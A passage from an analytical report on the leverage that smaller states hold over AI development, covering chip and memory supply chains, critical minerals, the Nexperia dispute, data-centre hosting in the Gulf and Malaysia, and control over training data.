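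The case shows that Taiwan's government has the legal means to stop chip exports and can announce a stop quickly, but it offers almost no evidence on whether a large buyer would give in or how Taiwan would cope with retaliation from one. Bloomberg suggests that Taiwanese officials had second thoughts, possibly because of the effect on TSMC. If so, even a threat to a tiny customer worried them, because every other customer was watching. The Diplomat warns that such threats could speed up efforts to buy chips elsewhere. Even so, in November 2025 Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said that chip controls were "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

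### South Korea's memory

To produce each token (a word or part of a word), an AI chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory, so reading a 70-gigabyte model once takes 70 / 3,350 = 0.021 seconds, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit would be about five, even with a more powerful processor. Operators serve many users with each read, which makes better use of the chip but doesn't remove the need for fast memory.

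Memory can therefore limit the number of AI chips. If each chip needs eight stacks, then

finished chips = the smallest of (processors, packaging slots, stacks / 8)

If TSMC can make and package 100,000 processors that each need eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but memory companies deliver only 640,000 stacks, buyers get 80,000 chips until more memory arrives. Memory makers can't quickly close such a gap with a new factory, which takes years to build. They can convert lines that make ordinary memory, but a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so converting lines leaves phone and computer makers short of memory.

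The earlier concentration figures for memory counted SK Hynix and Samsung separately, but both are Korean, so adding their shares better measures concentration by state. Their combined share was 79 percent in late 2025 and about 83 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a concentration index of roughly 7,200 by country, against 3,900 by firm. If Korean deliveries stopped, Micron could not come close to replacing them, and American developers would run short within weeks or months.

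In 2026 a mild version of such a cutoff happened without any government ordering it. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, whose forecast appears in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of phones and of PCs to fall about 14 percent each. It expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Part of the rise in the average price must therefore come from fewer cheap phones being sold.

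Memory is also an exception to the rule that a rise in an input's price does little damage, because it makes up a far larger share of a phone's cost than gallium does of a chip's. If memory were 15 percent of the cost and its price tripled, the phone would cost 30 percent more to make.

The shortage has made Korean memory more valuable to the United States than ever, but there is no public sign that the South Korean government has used this to win a political concession. The closest example is a US promise in November 2025 that any future chip tariff would treat South Korea no worse than a comparable exporter. But the promise was part of a trade deal in which South Korea pledged $350 billion of investment, and it came before most of the shortage. The gains from the shortage have gone mainly to the memory companies, through higher prices, and to the Korean treasury, through taxes.

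South Korea has good reasons not to threaten to cut off memory chip supplies. When chips are scarce, a cutoff would hurt buyers more, but the seller would also lose more revenue, and chips already made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024. The country relies on American troops for its defence against North Korea, and its memory companies rely on American chipmaking tools. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix send such tools to their factories in China, and later granted permission for only a year at a time.

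When memory is scarce, a government could press its companies to supply customers in friendly countries first. This might be a more practical form of leverage than an open threat. But the companies have already signed long supply agreements, and they would lose money and customers by breaking them.

### Japan's chip chemicals

Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, make most of the world's photoresist and nearly all of the kind that EUV machines need. The recipes are secret, and a chipmaker has to test a new resist for months before using it in production. Resists typically spoil within months, so factories can't stockpile years of supply. A complete cutoff of resist would stop leading-edge factories much sooner than a ban on new lithography machines would.

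In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three materials to South Korea, in what is probably the best-documented use of a chip chokepoint by a non-leading state. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese company to compensate Koreans it had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered such claims settled by a 1965 treaty. On 4 July 2019 it began to require a separate licence for each shipment of the three materials: photoresists for EUV, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens). In August it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Japan described these as security measures, but most observers saw them as retaliation for the court case.

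South Korea imported only about $144 million worth of the three materials from Japan in the first five months of 2019, but its chip exports, which depended on them, had exceeded $120 billion in 2018. Japan supplied about 92 percent of South Korea's imported photoresist, 94 percent of its imported fluorinated polyimide and 44 percent of its imported hydrogen fluoride.

The largest change was in hydrogen fluoride, as South Korean trade statistics show:

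| Year | South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $67 million |
| 2019 | $36 million |
| 2020 | $9 million |
| 2021 | $13 million |

Imports fell by 86 percent in two years, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running. They used up stocks, bought more from other countries and helped Korean suppliers such as Soulbrain produce purer acid. Japan also began approving some shipments in August 2019, so the chipmakers never faced a complete cutoff.

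Photoresist was much harder to replace, and Japan still supplied about four-fifths of South Korea's imports in 2021. Some of the rest came from a Belgian factory partly owned by the Japanese company JSR, so the trade statistics understated South Korea's dependence on Japanese companies. The American company DuPont also agreed to make EUV resist in South Korea. Because of the restrictions, Japan lost most of its market for the chemical that was easier to replace, but it kept its stronger position in photoresist.

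In 2019, South Korea did not change its position on the court ruling. It complained to the World Trade Organization and announced it would leave a military intelligence agreement with Japan, but suspended that decision in November after American pressure. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and Japan's beer exports to South Korea briefly fell to almost nothing. In March 2023, a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims, and Japan lifted its restrictions on the three materials that month.

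Japan got roughly the outcome it wanted, but the restrictions probably didn't cause it. Nearly four years had passed, Korean buyers had adapted, and Yoon wanted closer security ties with Japan anyway. The case suggests that a licence requirement with no real shortage behind it mostly encourages foreign customers to look for alternatives. It doesn't show what Japan could achieve by cutting off photoresist completely. South Korea was also about as strong as Japan and, like Japan, under American protection, whereas the United States could retaliate far more severely.

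Japan has since strengthened its control over one of the companies, JSR, which a state-backed fund agreed in 2023 to buy for about $6 billion. Ownership gives the government a more direct say over JSR's decisions than an export licence does, although officials said the purchase was meant to make the industry more competitive.

### Who benefits from cobalt and gallium

Akimitsu compares mining and refining with reserves, meaning deposits that miners could profitably extract at current prices.

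| Mineral | Largest reserves | Largest mine output | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | DR Congo, 50% | DR Congo, 73% | 79% |
| Graphite | China, 32% | China, 78% | 93% |
| Rare earths | China, 52% | China, 69% | 90% |
| Copper | Chile, 18% | Chile, 23% | 48% |

Cobalt is the clearest example of the difference between having ore and refining it. China has only 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves, but manufacturers can't use unrefined ore, and most Congolese cobalt has to go through Chinese refineries. If the Congo stops selling, the refineries lose their main source of material first, and manufacturers run short only when stocks run down. If China stops selling, manufacturers lose refined cobalt directly, and the Congo loses its main customer. China can choose which foreign companies to supply, whereas the Congo has few other refineries to sell to. Chinese companies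 also own many of the largest Congolese mines.

The Congo has some power over the price of cobalt. Its government suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the suspension with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled over the year. The government wanted to raise revenue after a long fall in prices. This makes the Congo look more like an oil exporter than a country with leverage over AI. Cobalt matters to AI mainly through batteries, and many batteries now contain none.

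The Congolese position might last longer, however. Other countries can build refineries, as Akimitsu stresses, but half the world's cobalt reserves are in the Congo. If several countries did build refineries, the Congo could choose between buyers and ask for more. Building them will be slow, because investors need a secure supply of ore and customers who will stay when a Chinese competitor cuts its price. The Congo could also refine more of its own ore, but it would need far more reliable electricity.

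Gallium is a by-product of processing other ores, and can be recovered at alumina refineries, which process aluminium ore. Almost all of the world's primary supply comes from China. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc processing could supply five times current production. The obstacle is a lack of recovery equipment, which a government could pay for.

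In 2023, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment. It banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. China gave up little in sales. World gallium production in 2025, about 909 tonnes, would be worth only about $450 million at an illustrative price of $500 a kilogram.

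These controls did not stop the United States from tightening its own controls in 2024. China had more success in the autumn of 2025, when it threatened much wider restrictions on rare earths. In the truce that followed, Washington agreed to a one-year suspension of its new Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. China suspended its gallium and germanium ban until late November 2026. This suggests that gallium alone gave China too little leverage and it needed to threaten several important supplies at once. A non-leading state with only one such mineral could not make that threat, and would be much more vulnerable to American tariffs and financial sanctions.

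### Nexperia: a company without its factories

In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chip company in Nijmegen, but could not make its factories in China deliver. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia does not make AI processors, but it ships more than 110 billion simple chips a year, such as transistors and diodes, which cars and most other electronic products need.

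Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe and sent them to China, where workers cut them up, packaged the chips and shipped them back to customers. According to Wingtech's chairman, cited in S&P Global's *Dutch move on Nexperia triggers nervousness among auto suppliers and OEMs*, about 80 percent of its capacity for finished products was in mainland China. In Liu and Turobov's terms, the Netherlands held the headquarters and China held most of the territorial position in the last step of production.

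The United States had already put Wingtech on an export blacklist. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed, according to court papers cited in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, who suspected Zhang of moving technology and money abroad, used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952 to gain power over the company's decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the court case was separate from the minister's order.

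China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda had to shut a plant in Mexico, according to the Associated Press' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order, calling the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill.

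China's export ban therefore succeeded in pressuring the minister, though the trade truce also mattered. The Dutch were not party to the deal that released the chips. The court did not yield to the ban and left Zhang suspended and the shares under management.

The end of the ban also did not reunite the company. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accused the Chinese units of ignoring instructions from headquarters, refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Headquarters had its own chokepoint, because the Chinese factories had relied on European wafers. But by late December the Chinese unit had told customers it had enough Chinese wafers for all of 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. If that was true, it had replaced its European supply in about three months. Headquarters was still adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines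 almost a year later.

The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. Wingtech had sued in Dongguan, China, for about $1.2 billion and the return of its control over Nexperia. Nexperia had brought its own $2 billion claim, accusing Wingtech of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million, and let Nexperia's court-appointed managers look for new investors. These managers say the Chinese subsidiaries are now in effect separate and under Wingtech's control, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the managers have proposed a formal split that would give outside investors control of everything outside China, but the managers deny that they are now seeking one.

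Wingtech has also lost heavily. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell 93 percent from a year earlier, to about 2.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The Dutch have kept the headquarters, the patents and the European wafer plants, but not the factories that finished most of the chips.

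## Hosting data centres: land, electricity and jurisdiction

China could stop Nexperia's exports because the factories were on Chinese soil. A state that hosts a data centre for a foreign AI company has similar control over the building. Far more states can offer land and electricity than can make chips or lithography machines, but this also lets a company that dislikes one host's terms look for another.

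### Why AI companies build abroad

The main reason is time. In 2023, a new American power source took an average of five years to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in the early 2000s, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A data centre typically waits one to three years for its own connection, or up to seven in Northern Virginia, but the grid must also have enough spare power to supply it.

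Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre, which they value at roughly $10 billion over its life in the United States. They then calculated how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

| Change | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
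| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

AI companies therefore care more about getting electricity quickly than getting it cheaply. The study estimates that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. These estimates rest partly on announced schedules, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

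In the model, a site in the UAE is worth only about 3.5 percent more than an American one, or some $350 million per 100 megawatts. A company that could build in either place would build at home rather than make concessions worth more than that. The host can ask for much more if the company has run out of American sites with power. Local opposition is making such sites harder to find, and legislators in several US states have proposed bills to block new data centres.

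Gulf governments also offer capital. Being near users matters less for now, because most AI services tolerate a short delay. But some countries' privacy laws require certain work to be done within their borders.

### Whose soil, whose company and whose chips

A data centre can be subject to several governments at once. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examine how much compute a country has on its territory, and the nationalities of the companies that own the data centres and of the chip suppliers.

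Governments can have different kinds of authority over a data centre. A company's home state can exercise authority over the company's sites abroad. The American CLOUD Act, for example, lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store in other countries. States that control chip exports can use licences to set conditions on where the chips go and who uses them.

A single data centre site can hold chips for both local and foreign companies. Under preliminary terms reported in May 2025, about a fifth of the chips for a new campus in Abu Dhabi would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies.

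| Question | American company's share | G42's share |
|---|---|---|
| Whose soil? | UAE | UAE |
| Whose company runs the chips? | United States | UAE |
| Whose company designed the chips? | United States | United States |

The UAE can cut the electricity to either share, and Washington can refuse to license more chips for either. But Washington has direct legal authority over the operator only in the American share. Reassigning chips from one share to the other would therefore change who controls them, even if the servers stayed in place.

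Hawkins and colleagues counted the cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, of nine providers with about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Of those countries, 24 had chips suited to training and nine had only chips for inference. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The number of regions is a poor guide to size. The United States and China had 48 of the 132 regions, or 36 percent, but Epoch AI estimates that they have more than 80 percent of the world's AI compute.

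Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies. The European data centres still depend largely on American chips.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead weights data centres by investment. It covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the value, and domestic companies operated 11 percent of the value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 percent of the value. Without those projects, the American share of the value rises to 75 percent. The data end in 2024, before the largest Gulf deals.

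### What a host can do

A government has several ways to use a data centre on its territory:

| Step | What the host gains | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or refuse permits and power | A say before construction | The company may build elsewhere |
| Tax the operator | Revenue | High taxes deter the next project |
| Inspect the site | A count of the chips | Hardware reveals little about what the software is doing |
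| Require reports | Information about customers and large jobs | Operators may not know what their customers are running |
| Demand a share of capacity | Compute for local users | The best models still come from abroad |
| Halt operations | An immediate loss for the operator | Local users may lose service too |

The host's bargaining position improves once the company has built its data centre. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in mines and oil fields and called it the obsolescing bargain. A foreign investor gets good terms before it spends its money, and the host can demand better terms for itself afterwards. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data centre at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month. Two months without power would cost the company more in revenue than it gained by choosing the UAE over the United States.

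Operators replace AI chips every three to six years, whereas an oil field stays valuable for decades. The host state therefore soon needs another delivery, and the government that licenses chip exports can refuse it or withhold licences for the next phase of construction. The operator can also stop updating the models on the site or move its work to other data centres.

How easily it can move the work depends on its spare capacity. Let *u* be the share of the company's total capacity that is in use, and *h* the share located in the host country. If the host halts its data centres, the others have to run at

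new utilisation = u / (1 − h)

Suppose the host shuts off sites that hold 5 percent of the company's capacity. If the company uses 70 percent of its chips on average, as the Carnegie model assumes, utilisation at the remaining sites rises to 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74 percent, and customers may not notice. If 97 percent of the chips are busy at peak hours, the remaining sites would need to run at 102 percent, so the company would have to turn some customers away or slow the service for everyone.

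Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host compute with OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give a country or bloc influence if it could credibly take that share offline. This is plausible while chips are scarce and data centres run nearly full, but much less so after a building boom. Unlike OPEC's members, which own their oil, most hosts of AI data centres own neither the chips nor the models. They would also need to keep several foreign companies and governments from retaliating.

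### Inference and training

Hosting inference gives a state a different kind of leverage from hosting training. Halting inference cuts a company's revenue immediately, but the company can run copies of the same model at many sites and send requests to whichever is available. A host state therefore has more influence if its data centres serve a large region that other sites can't easily cover, or if its laws keep local data from leaving the country.

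A frontier training run needs a very large cluster for weeks or months, and few other sites could replace that cluster. A host state that halted a run could delay the new model and everything the developer planned to sell with it. The developer saves its progress regularly, so it would lose time but not all its work. If the host state seized the parameters, it might obtain the model.

The US government does not want the most important training to happen where a foreign government could interfere. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends keeping that training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying other partners with less compute than frontier training requires. Most hosts will therefore be offered inference, which is easier to replace. A close ally such as Britain or Australia has a better chance of hosting training but is less likely to threaten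 to stop it.

### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have made the largest attempts to become hosts. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project with American partners. Under the agreement, the UAE was expected to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 such chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so a year's imports would need roughly a gigawatt of power.

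In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones at home, and to align its security rules with Washington's so that chips do not reach China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, for G42, and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on the condition that both meet security and reporting requirements. Because Washington approves chips in batches, it can still block the next batch.

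Much less capacity exists than has been announced. In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, finished the two buildings that will provide the campus's first 200 megawatts, but they were only entering testing, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That is 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

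The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Running constantly, 10 gigawatts would consume about 88 terawatt-hours a year, or 11 percent of the electricity all six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023. The region could supply that much, but it could not host most of the world's AI.

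Saudi Arabia's May 2025 deals included more than $80 billion of investment between Saudi and American companies. That November, the two governments signed a memorandum that gave Saudi Arabia access to advanced American AI systems, with safeguards. Humain signed agreements with AMD, Cisco, xAI and others for almost 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. Its target for 2030 is 1.9 gigawatts, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, so some of the agreed capacity is probably planned for after 2030 or may never be built. Humain planned to open its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, in 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each.

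So far the United States has held most of the leverage in its dealings with the Gulf. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the UAE could not ask for much, because even persuading the United States to export the chips was difficult. The UAE obtained chips and American partners, but no known guarantee that it would get each new frontier model.

### Malaysia

Malaysia grew into a data centre hub with less state money and less diplomacy. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, which had land and electricity. New data centres in Malaysia get a grid connection in less than three years, compared with more than five around Tokyo.

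By November 2024, a state committee in Johor had rejected nearly 30 percent of the data centre applications it had received, mostly to protect water and electricity supplies. Rejecting them gave the state some control over what companies built, but it was not an attempt to influence foreign AI policy.

Malaysia's national government had to deal with the American chips in the country's data centres. In March 2025 four Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips and used them to train a model. Neither the location of the servers nor the origin of the chips revealed who was using them. In July, while the United States was reportedly drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian government began to require a permit to re-export American AI chips. In a trade agreement in October, it also agreed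 to align its policy with American export controls.

Malaysia could in principle use its powers to inspect data centres and demand reports as a bargaining tool against the United States. Instead, it has used similar powers largely to reassure the US government, because its data centres would soon be out of date without new chips.

### Data centres as military targets

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. These were the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure, according to *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026). Iran was at war with the United States and attacking Gulf states that hosted American forces. Iran said it attacked the data centres because of American support for the Gulf's AI industry, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning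 AI Industry*.

Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. In April its armed forces published a video threatening OpenAI's planned site on the Abu Dhabi campus, with a map showing the site beside an air base used by American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Amazon's services from the damaged sites were still disrupted.

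Six unnamed sources told Reuters that the UAE had responded by planning to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with their own air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Khazna finished the first two buildings in December, so the change may apply mainly to later phases.

War also weakens the economic case for building in the UAE. In the Carnegie model, a short conflict that delays construction by six months leaves a UAE site worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a longer conflict the gap is 7.8 percent, and the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries in the study. Even the longer scenario may understate the loss, because it assumes that war insurance costs 1 percent of the investment a year, while one estimate made after the fighting began put the price at $5 million for $100 million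 of cover.

The Middle East Institute argues that Iran failed to frighten investors away. The finished buildings are some evidence for this, but construction had begun before the war. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that OpenAI was continuing its work in the UAE while pulling back from other foreign sites.

Besides the damage they cause, the strikes weaken a host's leverage. Operators who fear an attack will keep spare capacity in other countries, which also protects them if the host threatens to switch off the power.

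### Trading data centres for access to models

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that states build secure data centres with AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. It adds that the companies would benefit too, because having compute abroad would strengthen their position against their own government. Chatham House more broadly recommends that states trade any specialised capability for long-term access to models or compute.

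In Leicht's more specific version, a host would offer about a gigawatt within one to two years, and the developer would promise customers there the same models as American customers, at the same time. He prefers deals with companies because agreements with the US government can become tied to other disputes. In December 2025, for instance, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain.

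The speed he asks for is a problem because, in the Carnegie estimates, only the UAE and the United States could clearly get even a 100-megawatt data centre running within two years. Britain, South Korea and Germany, which might want such a deal most, would take about three years or longer. The host would also have to win over residents who worry about electricity prices, water and land.

Enforcement is harder still, because the developer's own government can override the contract. Leicht argues that the developer would lobby Washington to avoid losing the data centre. That incentive could be strong, because a gigawatt brings in nearly $2 billion a month at the rate in the Carnegie model. But the developer in the June 2026 cut-off also had a strong commercial incentive to restore service, and the controls still lasted 18 days.

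The host could also enforce the deal itself by halting the data centre. This would work best if the site mainly served customers in other countries, since otherwise the host would cut off its own users. But it would punish the company for a decision by the American government. A host might do better to release electricity in stages, making each new block conditional on continued access to models. Withholding the next block would leave local users with the service they already had.

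Leicht said at the time that the June cut-off would not have broken such a deal, because Fable 5 had disappeared from the American market too, so everyone still had equal access. It would clearly have broken a promise of guaranteed access, which is what Forethought proposes.

Leicht's reading is right about Fable 5, but access remained equal only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time. A developer with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans and cut off the host country. American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June while most foreign users were still waiting, so a promise of equal access to that model would have been broken for at least four days.

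Leicht says a country that hosts data centres could get access to a restricted model like Mythos 5 only if its companies and agencies also met American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. To get the best models, the host would therefore have to give up some control over its choice of partners, as well as provide land and electricity.

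## Training data and the people who label it

A developer needs to copy data only once, so a country can't withdraw text that has already been used to train a model the way a host can cut the power to a running data centre. Still, every country has data, and governments often describe it as a national resource.

### What developers need at each stage

Pretraining, the first stage of training, takes the most data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, mostly from public web pages. Anyone can download billions of such pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that an American non-profit maintains. Developers also pay for archives of news, books and images. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

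The next stage uses smaller sets of written and rated answers, which data companies supply. Specialists such as lawyers and programmers also write hard tasks for the model and ways to check its solutions. A developer that loses one group of workers can hire another.

Once a model is in use, its developer can also learn from what users ask and which answers they correct. Cen and colleagues describe such feedback loops as common. The developer keeps these records on its own servers, so a government that forbids training on them can rarely check whether the developer obeys.

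### Four premises

The argument that a state can use data as leverage has four premises:

1. The data is valuable to the developer.
2. The developer can't replace it.
3. The state can keep the developer from getting it.
4. Going without it would cost the developer more than it costs the state.

All four have to hold for the same data.

| Data | Valuable? | Hard to replace? | Can the state exclude the developer? | Who loses more? |
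|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Yes, in bulk | No | Hardly | Probably the state |
| Minority-language text | Slightly | Partly | Partly | The state |
| Health records | For some medical models | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Industrial machine data | For robots and factory systems | Possibly | Yes, if the firms cooperate | Untested |

Public web text fails the second premise most clearly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how a model's prediction error falls as its training data grows. One part of the error is proportional to 1 / D^0.28, where D is the amount of data. If a state removes a share s of the data, that part grows by a factor of

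(1 − s)^(−0.28)

Under a scaling law for language models, removing 2 percent of the training data raises the part of a model's prediction error that depends on the amount of data by about 0.6 percent, and removing 20 percent raises it by about 6 percent. The formula treats all text as interchangeable, though, and a model that had never read any Brazilian text would do much worse on Brazilian law than these averages suggest.

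Public text is also hard to withhold, because copies exist abroad and a developer can train in a country with more permissive laws. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

Text in a language that is scarce online is harder to replace, but its speakers usually want developers to have more of it. Hindi makes up only about 0.2 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, although hundreds of millions of people speak it. In 2023, Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, using feedback from volunteers. If Iceland had refused, OpenAI would have lost almost nothing, and Icelanders would have had a model that was worse at their language.

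Withholding data can also fail because someone else has similar data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected over 300 hours of recorded speech for its own speech recognition software and declined to sell it to foreign technology companies. OpenAI nevertheless listed about 1,400 hours of Māori audio among the training data for Whisper, its speech recognition model.

Health records come closer to meeting all four premises. Hospitals and public health services keep them out of public view, and a government can require researchers to work on its own secure servers. British researchers trained a model called Foresight this way, on records from about 57 million people in England, with names removed. Because the data had never left its systems, the National Health Service was able to pause the project in 2025 after doctors' organisations objected that nobody had consulted them.

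General-purpose models learn most of their medicine from textbooks and research papers. Patient records matter more for predicting the course of an illness, but large American collections already exist. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, has assembled records of more than 300 million patients. A country with unusually complete lifelong records, such as Denmark, might still have something to offer, but if it refused access, its own patients might wait longer for useful tools.

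### Copies and synthetic data

A state can stop companies from copying its data in the future, but it can't easily take back what they have already copied. When Anthropic settled a lawsuit by book authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy its pirated files but could keep its models. Researchers are working on ways to remove particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch, but the material often resurfaces. Regulators can order a company to delete the whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done with some smaller companies, but a non-leading state would struggle to enforce such an order if the model is stored on American servers.

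Developers can replace some missing data with synthetic data, which a model generates. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster, and textbook-style synthetic text did worse in many subjects. Synthetic data therefore made human writing more useful for training but did not remove the need for it.

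*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when each model was trained on text from the one before, quality fell with every generation. Keeping a tenth of the original human data prevented most of the damage. Developers keep their old web archives, so a ban on new copying would not leave them with only model-generated text.

Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, learned to solve mathematics and coding problems by trial and error, without human examples of the reasoning. A program can't check an invented patient history or machine breakdown as easily, because checking it requires knowing what happens to real patients and machines. Synthetic data therefore weakens a state's leverage over general text and coding tasks more than its leverage over records of the physical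 world.

### Orders to stop training

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train models on its users' public posts. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains that posts could reveal people's religion, politics or sexual preferences, and that users who had written for friends and family could not have expected their posts to be used for training. Meta had notified Europeans by email and in its apps but had not notified Brazilians, who also had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

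Meta asked the authority to reconsider, and the authority refused on 10 July. Meta also suspended its generative AI features in Brazil, according to Verdict, so the order left Brazilian users without those features. On 30 August the authority lifted its order, except for data from people under 18, because Meta had promised clearer notices, an easier opt-out and technical safeguards. Digital Watch's *Meta complies with Brazil's data protection demands* reports that Meta began notifying users in early September.

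Brazil thus got better terms for its residents in about two months. But it is unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilian posts before the order and, if so, what would happen to that data. The authority left the question of whether such training is legal to its main inspection, and no final decision appears to be public.

A Brazilian court acted earlier in the process. On 3 November 2026, a São Paulo judge ordered Meta to stop collecting content from three press associations for training, and suspended new business terms due to take effect on 20 November. The associations said the terms would make media outlets give Meta free use of their content in order to stay on its platforms. The judge agreed that the harm would be "irreversible" once Meta had trained on the articles, according to The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026). The order is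 preliminary, and he issued it before hearing Meta's side. The fine for disobeying is one million reais (roughly $180,000) a day, which alone would hardly deter a company whose 2024 revenue was about $450 million a day.

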